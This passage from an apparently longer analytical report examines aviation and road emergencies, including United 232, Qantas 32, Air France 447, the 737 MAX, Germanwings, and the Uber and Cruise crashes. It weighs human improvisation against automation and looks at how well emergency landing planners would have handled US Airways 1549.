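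Steering a large airliner with only its engines was a much bigger departure from training. On 19 July 1989 a DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet when a metal disk in its tail engine broke apart. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes how the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. A DC-10 pilot can move the control surfaces only with hydraulic power. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had thought a total hydraulic failure so unlikely that none of them had asked for a procedure. The closest failure the crew had practised was the loss of two of the three systems.

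The crew began by following procedure. While they were working through the engine-shutdown checklist, which the captain had called for, the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges showed zero. The aircraft entered a descending right turn and did not respond to the controls. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew then deployed an emergency generator to run a backup hydraulic pump, but there was no fluid left to pump. They radioed the airline's maintenance centre, but its staff could tell them nothing new.

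Uneven thrust swings a DC-10's nose to one side, and because the wings are swept back and angled upwards, the aircraft also rolls and turns onto a new heading. Thrust also gives some control over climb and descent, but it is much less precise. An aircraft with a fixed tail setting keeps returning to one speed. If it flies too slowly, it sinks, gains speed, and then climbs until it is too slow again. This cycle, called a phugoid, takes about a minute on a large jet. A pilot with working controls corrects it without noticing, but the United crew could damp it only with small, well-timed thrust changes.

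The aircraft could also take as long as 20 to 40 seconds to respond to a throttle change. The crew had to start corrections for the landing that long before touchdown, while they were still guessing where the aircraft would be.

An off-duty United instructor sitting in first class offered to help, and the captain accepted immediately. After inspecting the wings from the cabin, the instructor took over the throttles, using both hands because the two remaining engines needed different settings. This left the captain and first officer free to work the other controls. United had taught cockpit teamwork for about ten years, and the NTSB saw the crew's cooperation as evidence that this training was valuable. The crew had therefore been trained to work together, but not to fly the plane the way they did.

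The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failure. The aircraft was lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway instead of the 9,000-foot one the controller had planned to use. The captain carried on because left turns were so difficult that changing runways looked more dangerous. In the last twenty seconds he called for the throttles to be closed, as a pilot does in a normal landing. Closing them would have removed the crew's only means of steering, and the instructor answered, "I can't pull'em off or we'll lose it".

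At about 100 feet, the nose and the right wing dropped. The aircraft hit the ground at about 215 knots, far above a normal landing speed, then broke up and burned. The official death toll of 111 excludes a passenger who died of his injuries 31 days later. The other 184 people on board survived.

The NTSB then had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same situation in a simulator. The pilots could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The investigators called landing at a chosen point "a highly random event" and decided that training would not help. They concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

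This is the clearest of the three examples of people inventing a method in flight, though the outcome was only partly safe. The crew discovered that thrust could level the wings, recruited someone to apply it, and got the aircraft to an airport where rescuers were waiting. They struggled most with precisely timing small corrections to a slow, regular oscillation, a task that suits a computer. The DC-10's autopilot was useless because it moved the same hydraulic controls as the pilots, but engineers have since tested flight computers that steer by thrust alone.

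### Qantas 32

The Qantas crew had far more time, and more of their aircraft still worked. One of the A380's four engines burst at about 7,000 feet, four minutes after take-off from Singapore on 4 November 2010, with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted about 650 damaged wires (*In-flight uncontained engine failure*, 2013). The aircraft's monitoring system, which shows each fault and the steps for dealing with it, filled with messages.

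The crew's first important decision was to stay in the air, and they kept reviewing it. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they flew a holding pattern near the airport while they worked through the messages. The autopilot still worked, so the captain used it to fly while the first officer read out procedures. The procedures took about 50 minutes.

The crew followed many procedures as written. They shut down the engine and tried repeatedly to discharge its two fire extinguishers, but received no confirmation that either had worked. They also started a fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure. They did not make the further transfers listed in later messages because they no longer trusted the fuel system. By then, one of the pilots had gone into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who also flew for Qantas pointed out a fuel leak on the entertainment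 system, which was showing video from a tail camera but was not designed to give the crew information in an emergency.

The captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote in a reply to a reader on his website that his first rule was never to act on a single indication (QF32.aero, *QF32 Book*, 2012). Before carrying out a checklist, the crew looked for signs in related systems that the problem was real. Many of the fuel and hydraulic checklists passed this test, but many others did not. The crew were still following a general rule for deciding when to follow more specific ones.

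In the best-known part of the story, de Crespigny stopped asking what had failed and asked what still worked. He borrowed the idea from Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director who had told his team to do the same during the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970. In Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history*, de Crespigny compares it to building "a Cessna out of the parts that are left". He needed two wings, enough engines and fuel, electrical power and brakes. In a passage from his 2012 book, reproduced in *Learning from Success*, he describes growing tired of reacting to alerts. He had replaced a growing list of faults with a short list of things a landing requires. In Rasmussen's terms, he stated the goal explicitly and reasoned from it.

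The captain gave this account of his thinking after the event. The ATSB confirms that, once the procedures were finished, the crew assessed what each system could still do. They also had to find out whether the aircraft could stop on the 4,000-metre runway. The onboard program for calculating landing distances at first gave no result. The crew had entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes over that limit. At or below the maximum weight, the program added a safety margin for every failed system, but above it the program added the margin only once. When the crew entered the true weight, the program therefore calculated a shorter landing distance despite the higher weight, with 100 metres of runway to spare.

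The crew stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway without using maximum braking throughout. Airbus later calculated that doing so would have left 1,700 metres. The program's conservative calculation could have led a less persistent crew to avoid a runway that was long enough.

Before the approach, the captain disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand to test how the damaged aircraft responded. The crew repeated the test each time they changed the configuration for landing. If a change had made the aircraft hard to control, they would have found out while they still had enough height to recover. The undamaged sensors could not have given them this information.

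The computers also contributed to the landing. During the approach they twice warned that the aircraft had too little energy, and the captain added thrust each time. The autopilot disconnected twice, and after the second time, at about 800 feet, he flew the rest by hand.

On the ground, fuel was leaking from the left wing, one set of brakes had reached 900 degrees Celsius and was still heating up, and an engine on the same side would not shut down. The crew kept everyone on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, then let the passengers leave by stairs on the other side rather than by the escape slides. Cabin crew stood ready to open the slides if a fire started. The ATSB cites an American study in which 8% of people in emergency evacuations were injured. The crew's manual described both ways of leaving the aircraft, but the crew had to weigh the chance of a fire against the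 near certainty of some injuries on the slides. Nobody was hurt. Airport firefighters, who had no procedure for stopping an engine that would not shut down, stopped it with foam about three hours after landing.

The ATSB found that the crew of Qantas Flight 32 had acted "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices", so it would be wrong to say they succeeded by ignoring procedures. According to Flight Safety Australia's *qf32 and the black swan* (2016), de Crespigny says that any Qantas crew would have been just as successful.

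He does regard the flight as evidence that airliners still need pilots. In *Technical Lessons from QF32* (QF32.aero, 2015), he argues that failed sensors fed bad data into the checklist logic, and that people have to resolve such unexpected situations. But he also suggests that the fuel computers probably needed an alternative program for such cases, like the one the flight controls already had. That would be an engineering solution, though only for this type of failure.

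### Why famous rescues cannot give a success rate

These reports prove that some actions were possible. Four people kept a DC-10 flying for 44 minutes with no hydraulic power, so crews are not always helpless without a procedure. The reports are also good evidence of how people reasoned, especially where the cockpit recorder captured it. The US Airways captain mentioned the Hudson less than a minute after the bird strike, so he did not invent his reasoning afterwards. The Qantas captain's change of approach is plausible and fits the official record, but the detail comes from someone who already knew that the flight had ended well.

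We cannot estimate the success rate that the theoretical arguments depend on from these reports, because people remember these flights for how well the crews did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 crews have faced emergencies beyond their training, 10 of them saved their aircraft, and three of those 10 became famous. Someone who knows only the famous flights sees three successes out of three, although the true rate is 20%. The same three flights would be just as famous if 45 of the 50 crews had succeeded, so we can infer almost nothing about the true rate from them.

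Adding every accident report would introduce the opposite bias, because investigators write their longest reports when an aircraft is badly damaged or people die. If a crew notice an odd fault, work around it and land without damage, the public may never hear of it. A fair estimate would have to include those flights and any in which a crew departed from a sound procedure and made matters worse.

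De Crespigny's claim about other Qantas crews is hard to test afterwards. Airbus recreated his flight in a simulator, with one of the pilots taking part, but its engineers were studying how the damaged aircraft handled and how far it needed to stop. They did not examine how crews respond to the flood of messages. The United simulator study came closer to a fair comparison because it gave other pilots a simulation of the same damage. Those pilots struggled, which suggests that the landing at Sioux City went better than most attempts would have.

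The crews were also unusual. The Qantas cockpit had five pilots, with more than 72,000 flying hours between them, because two senior captains were on board for a training check. United 232 had three crew members in the cockpit before the instructor joined them. Even on US Airways 1549, one pilot could fly while the other tried to restart the engines. These cases are better evidence for having several skilled people on board than for relying on a lone pilot. The ATSB did not consider a crew of one, but it thought that the normal Qantas crew would probably have coped without the extra pilots, perhaps by taking longer or dropping less important tasks.

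### Why drivers rarely get the chance

The US Airways crew had about 210 seconds after losing their engines, and the Qantas crew had an hour and three-quarters. A driver at 110 kilometres per hour who sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead will reach it in just over three seconds, and reacting and braking use up nearly all of that time. The driver may swerve, but has no time to compare plans, consult anyone or test how the car responds.

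Some car emergencies, such as brake failure on a long hill or a stuck accelerator, can leave the driver time to think. A driver without brakes might shift to a low gear, scrape along a barrier or turn up a side road. Most drivers have never practised for either emergency, and they often have no one beside them to help. Their successes are also harder to find than those of pilots, because cars do not carry cockpit voice recorders and investigators publish detailed reports on only a small share of road crashes. A driver who improvises well usually ends up with a damaged car and an insurance claim, and a failed attempt may be recorded only as a loss of control.

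## Accident reports in which the human, the computer or the handover failed

Other emergencies ended in deaths or injuries that a different response would probably have prevented. Five well-known cases from 2009 to 2023 involve errors by the people in charge, errors by the software, and badly timed handovers between them. Diagnosis failed most often of the five tasks in an emergency, but the cases also include failures to notice a problem, choose a safe goal and tell others.

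### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructs the next few minutes almost second by second.

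The captain had left for his rest period about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed, and the aircraft also lost the software protection that normally prevents a stall. One co-pilot took manual control and raised the nose to 11 degrees within seconds, so the aircraft climbed and slowed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and lasted 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

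The engines and control surfaces worked throughout. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. In the remaining control mode, the aircraft almost held level flight by itself, so the pilots needed to make only moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. They also needed to add some power, because the automatic throttle had just reduced thrust below what level flight required. A crew that did these two things and little else would probably have survived.

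The co-pilots noticed the problem at once, and 11 seconds after the disconnection one of them said they had lost the speeds, but they failed to diagnose what was happening. They never called for the unreliable airspeed procedure or mentioned a stall. They also told each other too little. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to make the aircraft do.

The computers also failed to show the pilots the cause of the problem. They had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

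Two other features of the design made the stall harder to recognise. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and then reappeared. As the long stall warning began, the bars indicated a slightly higher nose, and the BEA thinks the pilot may have been following them. The stall warning itself depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it again. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then, but it is still a design flaw for a warning to stop as the danger grows.

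Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned of this lack of practice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus's computers compared several sensors and gave up control when the sensors disagreed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS instead relied on one sensor and kept acting on its readings. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when the angle of attack appeared too high. According to Code7700, an aviation website, it was meant to make the aircraft behave like early 737s near a stall.

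On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport accident investigator, the KNKT, attributes the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS. This program could push the nose down again each time the crew raised it, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed.

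The software therefore failed at detection, because it responded to a stall that was not happening. The crew knew that the nose kept dropping, but they had to diagnose the behaviour of a system nobody had described to them. Their task was harder than that of the Air France crew, who had at least received a procedure for their problem.

People had also missed a chance to prevent the crash. The KNKT found that the aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics fitted the faulty sensor. The crew landed but made an incomplete entry in the defect record, and nobody fixed the fault. That flight shows a crew could survive such a failure, but one success is little evidence of how often others would. Molloy writes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and saw Boeing as the catalyst, but concluded that the disaster would not have happened without the other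 factors.

In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after MCAS again acted on false readings from one sensor. Regulators then grounded the type worldwide.

Boeing announced three changes to the software. MCAS would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, it would act only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overcome it with the control column. The last change made MCAS consistent with Boeing's usual preference for letting pilots exceed the computer's limits. Under the new design, MCAS stays off when the sensors disagree, even if the aircraft is close to a stall. Boeing accepted this, presumably because crews find it easier to fly without MCAS than to counteract it.

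### Germanwings 9525

The crash of Germanwings flight 9525 suggests that pilots should not have the last word, although the 737 MAX crashes suggest that they should. On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. According to the BEA's *Final Report Accident on 24 March 2015* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, now alone, changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available setting. The autopilot began the descent and stayed engaged until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps 10 minutes and 13 seconds after the change, killing all 150 people on board.

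An air traffic controller first asked about the aircraft's altitude just under three minutes into the descent and got no reply. Forty-four seconds later, someone outside the cockpit pressed the buzzer to request entry, and this was followed by knocking and then violent blows on the door. The co-pilot kept the door locked, and it was built to withstand such force to keep hijackers out.

The failure here was the human's choice of goal. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which neither he nor anyone else had reported to the airline or the authorities. The autopilot followed his commands accurately. The ground-proximity alarm sounded in the cockpit twenty-five seconds before impact, but the co-pilot, the only person who could respond, had caused the danger on purpose.

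Engineers could build an autopilot that rejects a target altitude below the mountains ahead, or one that climbs by itself when the ground-proximity alarm sounds. Either might have saved this flight. But the crew of US Airways 1549 heard repeated terrain alerts as they descended to the Hudson, and software that responded by raising the nose could have ruined their landing. Such a system must therefore determine whether a pilot has a good reason to fly towards the ground, which may not be possible from altitude and speed alone.

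Letting someone outside the cockpit take over would avoid this problem, but it would also give hijackers or hackers a new target. The BEA's recommendations covered other weaknesses, including the medical assessment of pilots, the limits of doctors' confidentiality, and pilots' fear of losing their income if they report an illness.

The crash is also relevant to plans for flying with fewer pilots. The co-pilot waited until the captain took a short break and left him alone. Extended minimum-crew operation would routinely leave one pilot alone for longer. Supporters can reply that hazardous pilots are extremely rare and that better automation could protect against them. But the automation would have to overrule a conscious pilot, which goes well beyond taking over from one who has collapsed.

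### Uber in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the software classified Herzberg in the last few seconds before the crash.

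| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
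| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software misjudged her movement. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It then predicted her path from how objects of the new type normally move. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally travel along it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

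The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds without braking. So even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software wrongly classified Herzberg as a bicycle, it could still have stopped the car in time if it had predicted that she would keep crossing.

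When the software did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. When it ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision entirely. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

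The supervising employee failed to notice the danger in time. Her phone was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

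The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber's cameras could have revealed the habit, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. According to Fortune (2019), the company had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The software still depended on a human for emergency braking.

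The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and varied how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians. The results are probably optimistic, but they suggest that a simpler computer already in the car could have helped.

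### Cruise in San Francisco

A computer can also cause harm by carrying out a sensible routine in the wrong situation. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then carried out its programmed pull-over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, towards the side of the road. She survived with serious injuries.

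Pulling over is a good response to most collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. The Stanford proposal would normally count stopping in the lane as a failure if the car could have kept going. In this case, however, the taxi was already in the safest available state when it first stopped, and pulling over injured the woman further.

In Rasmussen's terms, this was a failure of rule-based behaviour. The routine suited collisions in general but was dangerous here because the woman was under the car. The software acted in line with its goal, but it misidentified where she was and wrongly moved the car. A human driver who had seen her disappear beneath the front of the car would usually have understood, through ordinary contextual judgement and without a sensor under the floor, that moving could crush her.

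The remedy is simple in hindsight. A designer could require the car to stay still after hitting a person until a remote agent or someone at the scene had confirmed that it was safe to move. The case therefore supports the foresight argument, but it also shows that designers can use one accident to write a rule for every later car. We cannot tell from this case how many other harmful exceptions remain undiscovered.

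### More automation or less

People who favour automation can cite several of these cases in support of it. The NTSB told the United States Senate that the large majority of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018 were linked to human error, and that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance technology could greatly reduce the number. Volvo's braking system might have saved Herzberg, and an autopilot that blocked a descent into a mountain might have saved the Germanwings passengers. On Air France 447, a program could have held a suitable nose angle and thrust for the minute or so that the airspeed readings were unreliable. This would have required no improvisation, since pilots already had a procedure for it.

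The figure for human error is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts crashes to which people contributed. A computer in the same situation would have prevented some of them and perhaps caused others. Uber's software was not subject to the distraction that the NTSB described, but it still failed to identify a person crossing the road.

The 737 MAX provides the strongest case for less automation. Without MCAS, the faulty sensor could still have produced misleading warnings, but it could not have made the tail repeatedly push the nose down. A driver in Tempe with no software to rely on would have had more reason to watch the road. If the Air France pilots had regularly flown by hand at high altitude, they might have treated the loss of the autopilot as a minor problem.

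This reading is also incomplete, because removing a system would bring back the accidents it prevented as well as end those it caused. More hand-flying would give pilots more practice but also more opportunities for error. Drivers without automation often look at their phones too. To decide between the two readings, we would need to know how many accidents each change would add and remove, and reports on individual crashes cannot provide those totals.

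In the Air France, Boeing and Uber cases, the computer or its makers had information that the human needed and did not provide it in time. Airbus's computers had detected inconsistent speeds but displayed no message about them. Boeing had not told the pilots about MCAS. Uber's software detected an emergency a full second before it sounded an alert. Better communication would not have guaranteed a good outcome, especially in Tempe, where even an immediate alert would have given an operator who was looking at a phone only 1.2 seconds to react. But supporters of more automation and supporters of less could both accept better communication as a goal.

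Germanwings and the Cruise taxi do not fit this pattern. The Germanwings co-pilot understood what the aircraft was doing, and the taxi had nobody on board to inform. Both cases concern who or what has the power to act, and they suggest that neither a human nor a computer should have unlimited control just because the other is sometimes wrong.

### Judging a crash when the ending is known

People who know how a series of events ended tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen the outcome. This hindsight bias affects every accident report, because investigators begin with the crash and work backwards. The investigators of Air France 447 had more than a year to study 1,300 recorded parameters, while the co-pilots had 46 seconds before the long stall warning, with a different alarm sounding for 34 of those seconds.

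The BEA partly corrected for this by studying other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, yet their flights ended safely. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA therefore judged that other crews were likely to ignore a first, brief stall warning as this crew had. Without that comparison, the co-pilots' reaction would look unusually incompetent. But the BEA found it much harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up.

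Before Air France Flight 447 crashed, Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice could block the airspeed probes. They considered the risk under control because there was a written procedure and earlier incidents had ended safely, with no aircraft straying far from its path. They didn't realise that crews were not using the procedure. Air France fitted replacement probes to the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

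Hindsight can also affect how investigators divide up the blame. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. The same facts would support naming Uber's failures as the probable cause and the operator's inattention as a contributing factor, given the limits of human vigilance that Bainbridge described in 1983. The operator chose to stream a show, but a more conscientious replacement would still have been supervising a system that gave 0.2 seconds' warning.

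Proposed fixes are also difficult to judge. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Boeing said its changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash from ever happening again. Both claims may be true, but engineers who know what went wrong can usually design something that handles that one case. A harder test would use an emergency the designers have not seen. Giving the same emergency to several crews and several programs would also show whether the first crew did unusually badly.

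## Reconstructions and tests: computers given the same emergencies

Engineers can rebuild an emergency from recorded data and give it to other pilots or to a computer. US Airways 1549 is well suited to this because the flight recorder captured the aircraft's position, height and speed, and because the question is narrow, namely whether the aircraft could have glided to a runway after both engines lost thrust. Pilots and several computer programs have attempted this glide in simulation. After United 232, NASA built a computer that steers an airliner with its engines and tested it in real flight.

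### Pilots fly the return to LaGuardia

In April 2009 the NTSB took a group that included Airbus, US Airways and the pilots' union to Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The group set a simulator to the weight, wind and temperature of the accident flight. The pilots began just before the bird strike and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust. Investigators discarded five of the 20 attempts because of poor data or simulator faults.

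| Runway | Usable attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

These pilots had a large advantage over the real crew. They had been fully briefed on what would fail and roughly when, so they could turn without first working out what had happened. The investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow time for recognising the failure and choosing what to do, and the aircraft did not reach the runway. One failed attempt is weak evidence by itself. The success rate of 8 in 15 is also imprecise, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths.

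Even so, a crew would want much better odds before turning back. The NTSB pointed out that a direct return to LaGuardia would have crossed Manhattan, so a glide that fell short could have killed people on the ground as well as those on board.

The same group also practised landing on the river. When Airbus certified the A320 for water landings, it assumed a shallow descent of about half a degree at touchdown. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, the pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot did better, by flying fast just above the water and letting the aircraft slow down. The real captain touched down at 3.4 degrees, near the steep end of what briefed pilots achieved. By this measure, his handling of the last few seconds was fairly ordinary, and the certification assumption was unrealistic. A landing planner is meant to help with a different kind of decision, such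 as his choice of the river.

### How a landing planner works

Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a landing planner that her team had written in 2004 and 2005, before the flight 1549 accident, for aircraft that lose all thrust. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* (2010), she gave it the A320's gliding performance and the data from the flight, and otherwise left it unchanged. It produced a complete landing plan in under a second on an ordinary computer.

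The program first estimates how far the aircraft can glide in each direction and lists the runways inside that area. It then gives each runway a score between 0 and 1. Length, width, landing aids and distance from the edge of the reachable area each contribute up to 0.15, and headwind, crosswind, surface quality and airport facilities up to 0.1 each. All of LaGuardia's runways are 7,000 feet long and 150 feet wide, so their order depended on the wind. Runway 31 faced into the wind and scored 0.99. Runway 13 is the same strip used in the opposite direction, and it scored 0.90 because the wind would have been behind the aircraft.

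The designers chose the weights themselves, and Atkins expects experts to revise them. The weight given to the facilities score is hard to defend. This score favours airports where mechanics can repair the aircraft, yet it counts as much as the crosswind, which can push an aircraft without engine power off the runway.

Next, the planner looks for a route to the highest-scoring runway. It uses a result published by the mathematician L. E. Dubins in 1957 about the shortest path for a vehicle that can only move forwards and has a minimum turning radius. Unless the runway is very close, that path is a turn, a straight line and another turn. The planner calculates how much height the aircraft would lose along it. If the aircraft would arrive too high, the planner lengthens the final approach or adds an S-shaped detour. If the aircraft would hit the ground before reaching the runway, the planner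 tries the next runway on the list.

The height calculation depends on the glide ratio, which is the distance an aircraft travels forwards for each foot it descends. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (Paul, Hole and colleagues, 2017) uses a ratio of 17.25 to 1 for an A320 in a straight glide. When the aircraft banks to turn, its lift tilts too, and only the vertical part of the lift holds it up. The glide ratio in a turn is therefore the straight ratio multiplied by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 14.92 at 30 degrees. The radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed, and is 7,766 feet at 225 knots and 30 degrees of bank.

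These figures allow a rough version of the planner's calculation. Flight 1549 peaked at about 3,060 feet, flying away from LaGuardia. A half-turn at 30 degrees of bank is 24,400 feet long (π times the radius). At the turning glide ratio of 14.92, the aircraft would lose about 1,635 feet of height. At the straight glide ratio of 17.25, the remaining 1,425 feet would carry it about 4 nautical miles. But the half-turn would also leave it 2.6 nautical miles to one side of its original track, and the pilot would still have to line up with a runway. The near end of runway 22 was about 4.5 miles away when the birds struck, so the margin was very thin.

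A steeper turn would have saved height. At 45 degrees of bank the glide ratio falls to 12.19, but the turn is so much shorter that the aircraft loses only about 1,155 feet. This is why the last workable routes that Paul and colleagues found all use 45 degrees. But the wings then have to produce 41% more lift than in level flight, which brings the aircraft closer to a stall.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft is already gliding at 225 knots, but it had slowed to 185 knots by its highest point, and a pilot without engines can gain speed only by giving up height. Over the next 40 seconds the aircraft dropped 1,410 feet while accelerating to 210 knots. By conservation of energy, the extra speed accounts for roughly 440 feet of that drop. Accelerating from 185 to 225 knots would have taken about 730 feet. Subtracting 730 feet at the start of the example cuts the straight glide from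 4 nautical miles to 2. The pilot could have recovered some of the height by slowing down again before landing, but the aircraft would have been dangerously low over the city until then.

### Why the time limits differ

Atkins reports that LaGuardia was reachable if the aircraft began its approach within about 16 seconds. Paul and colleagues give 28 seconds, or 36 with a better glide ratio. Most of the gap between 16 and 28 exists because the times are measured from different starting points.

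Paul and colleagues measure time from the moment the captain said "birds", while Atkins measures it from the aircraft's highest point, about 16 seconds later. Her planner found a route 4, 8 and 12 seconds after that point but not 16 seconds after it, so her last route came about 28 seconds after the captain's call. The coordinates confirm that both studies found their last route from the same recorded position.

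The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two planners made different assumptions.

| | Atkins | Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Glide speed | 160 knots | 225 knots |
| Straight glide ratio | About 15.2 to 1 | 17.25 to 1 or 19 to 1 |
| Bank angle in turns | 35 degrees | 20, 30 or 45 degrees |
| Wind | 13.4 knots from the north-west | None |
| Greatest height of the aircraft | Just over 3,000 feet | 3,352 feet |

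Atkins assumes a speed of 160 knots, which isn't cautious, although she describes some of her assumptions that way. According to the NTSB, the lowest speed with a proper margin above the stall was about 204 knots before the crew extended the flaps. A lower speed gives a tighter turn, so her planner used turns that the aircraft probably could not have flown safely. Paul and colleagues start the aircraft nearly 300 feet above the NTSB's figure for its height, which adds about 0.8 nautical miles of gliding distance at their glide ratio.

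The planners also chose different runways. From the last workable position, Atkins's planner found a path only to runway 22, while the one built by Paul and colleagues found a path only to runway 13. A crew given both plans would have had no time to find out which was right.

The 36-second limit comes from a glide ratio of 19 to 1, which Paul and colleagues calculated from simulator data. They consider this ratio reasonable because the left engine was running at about 30% power, though they admit that nobody knows how much thrust a damaged engine produces at that setting. By gliding 10% farther for each foot of height lost, the aircraft could have flown away from the airport for another eight seconds and still returned. The paper's description of the failed search at 32 seconds mistakenly gives the aircraft's position at 40 seconds. The 28-second limit is probably still about right, because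 Atkins's planner independently found no route from the 32-second position.

The captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and began his distress call about 10 seconds later. The 28-second limit passed while he was still speaking, or just after he finished. By 36 seconds he was repeating a heading from the controller, who first offered him a runway 55 seconds after the "birds" call. The NTSB's attempt with a 35-second delay failed, which is consistent with these limits.

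This timing is the best argument for putting a planner in the cockpit. The crew sensibly spent the time they had for turning back on recognising the failure, dividing the work and calling for help. A computer could have shown them a route almost at once. Atkins quotes the aviation writer William Langewiesche, who complained that the Airbus's computers already had data on its height, the wind and the location of nearby runways, yet gave the crew no help. She proposes showing the route to the pilots, who would accept or reject it, and sending it to air traffic control at the same time. The controller would then have known which runways were out of reach. Instead, he assigned a heading that led away from LaGuardia and suggested Newark about 20 seconds before the aircraft reached the water.

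But the pilots would have had only about 16 seconds between taking control and the last chance to turn. In that time they would have had to decide whether to trust a route they could neither check nor abandon halfway.

### What the planners knew in advance

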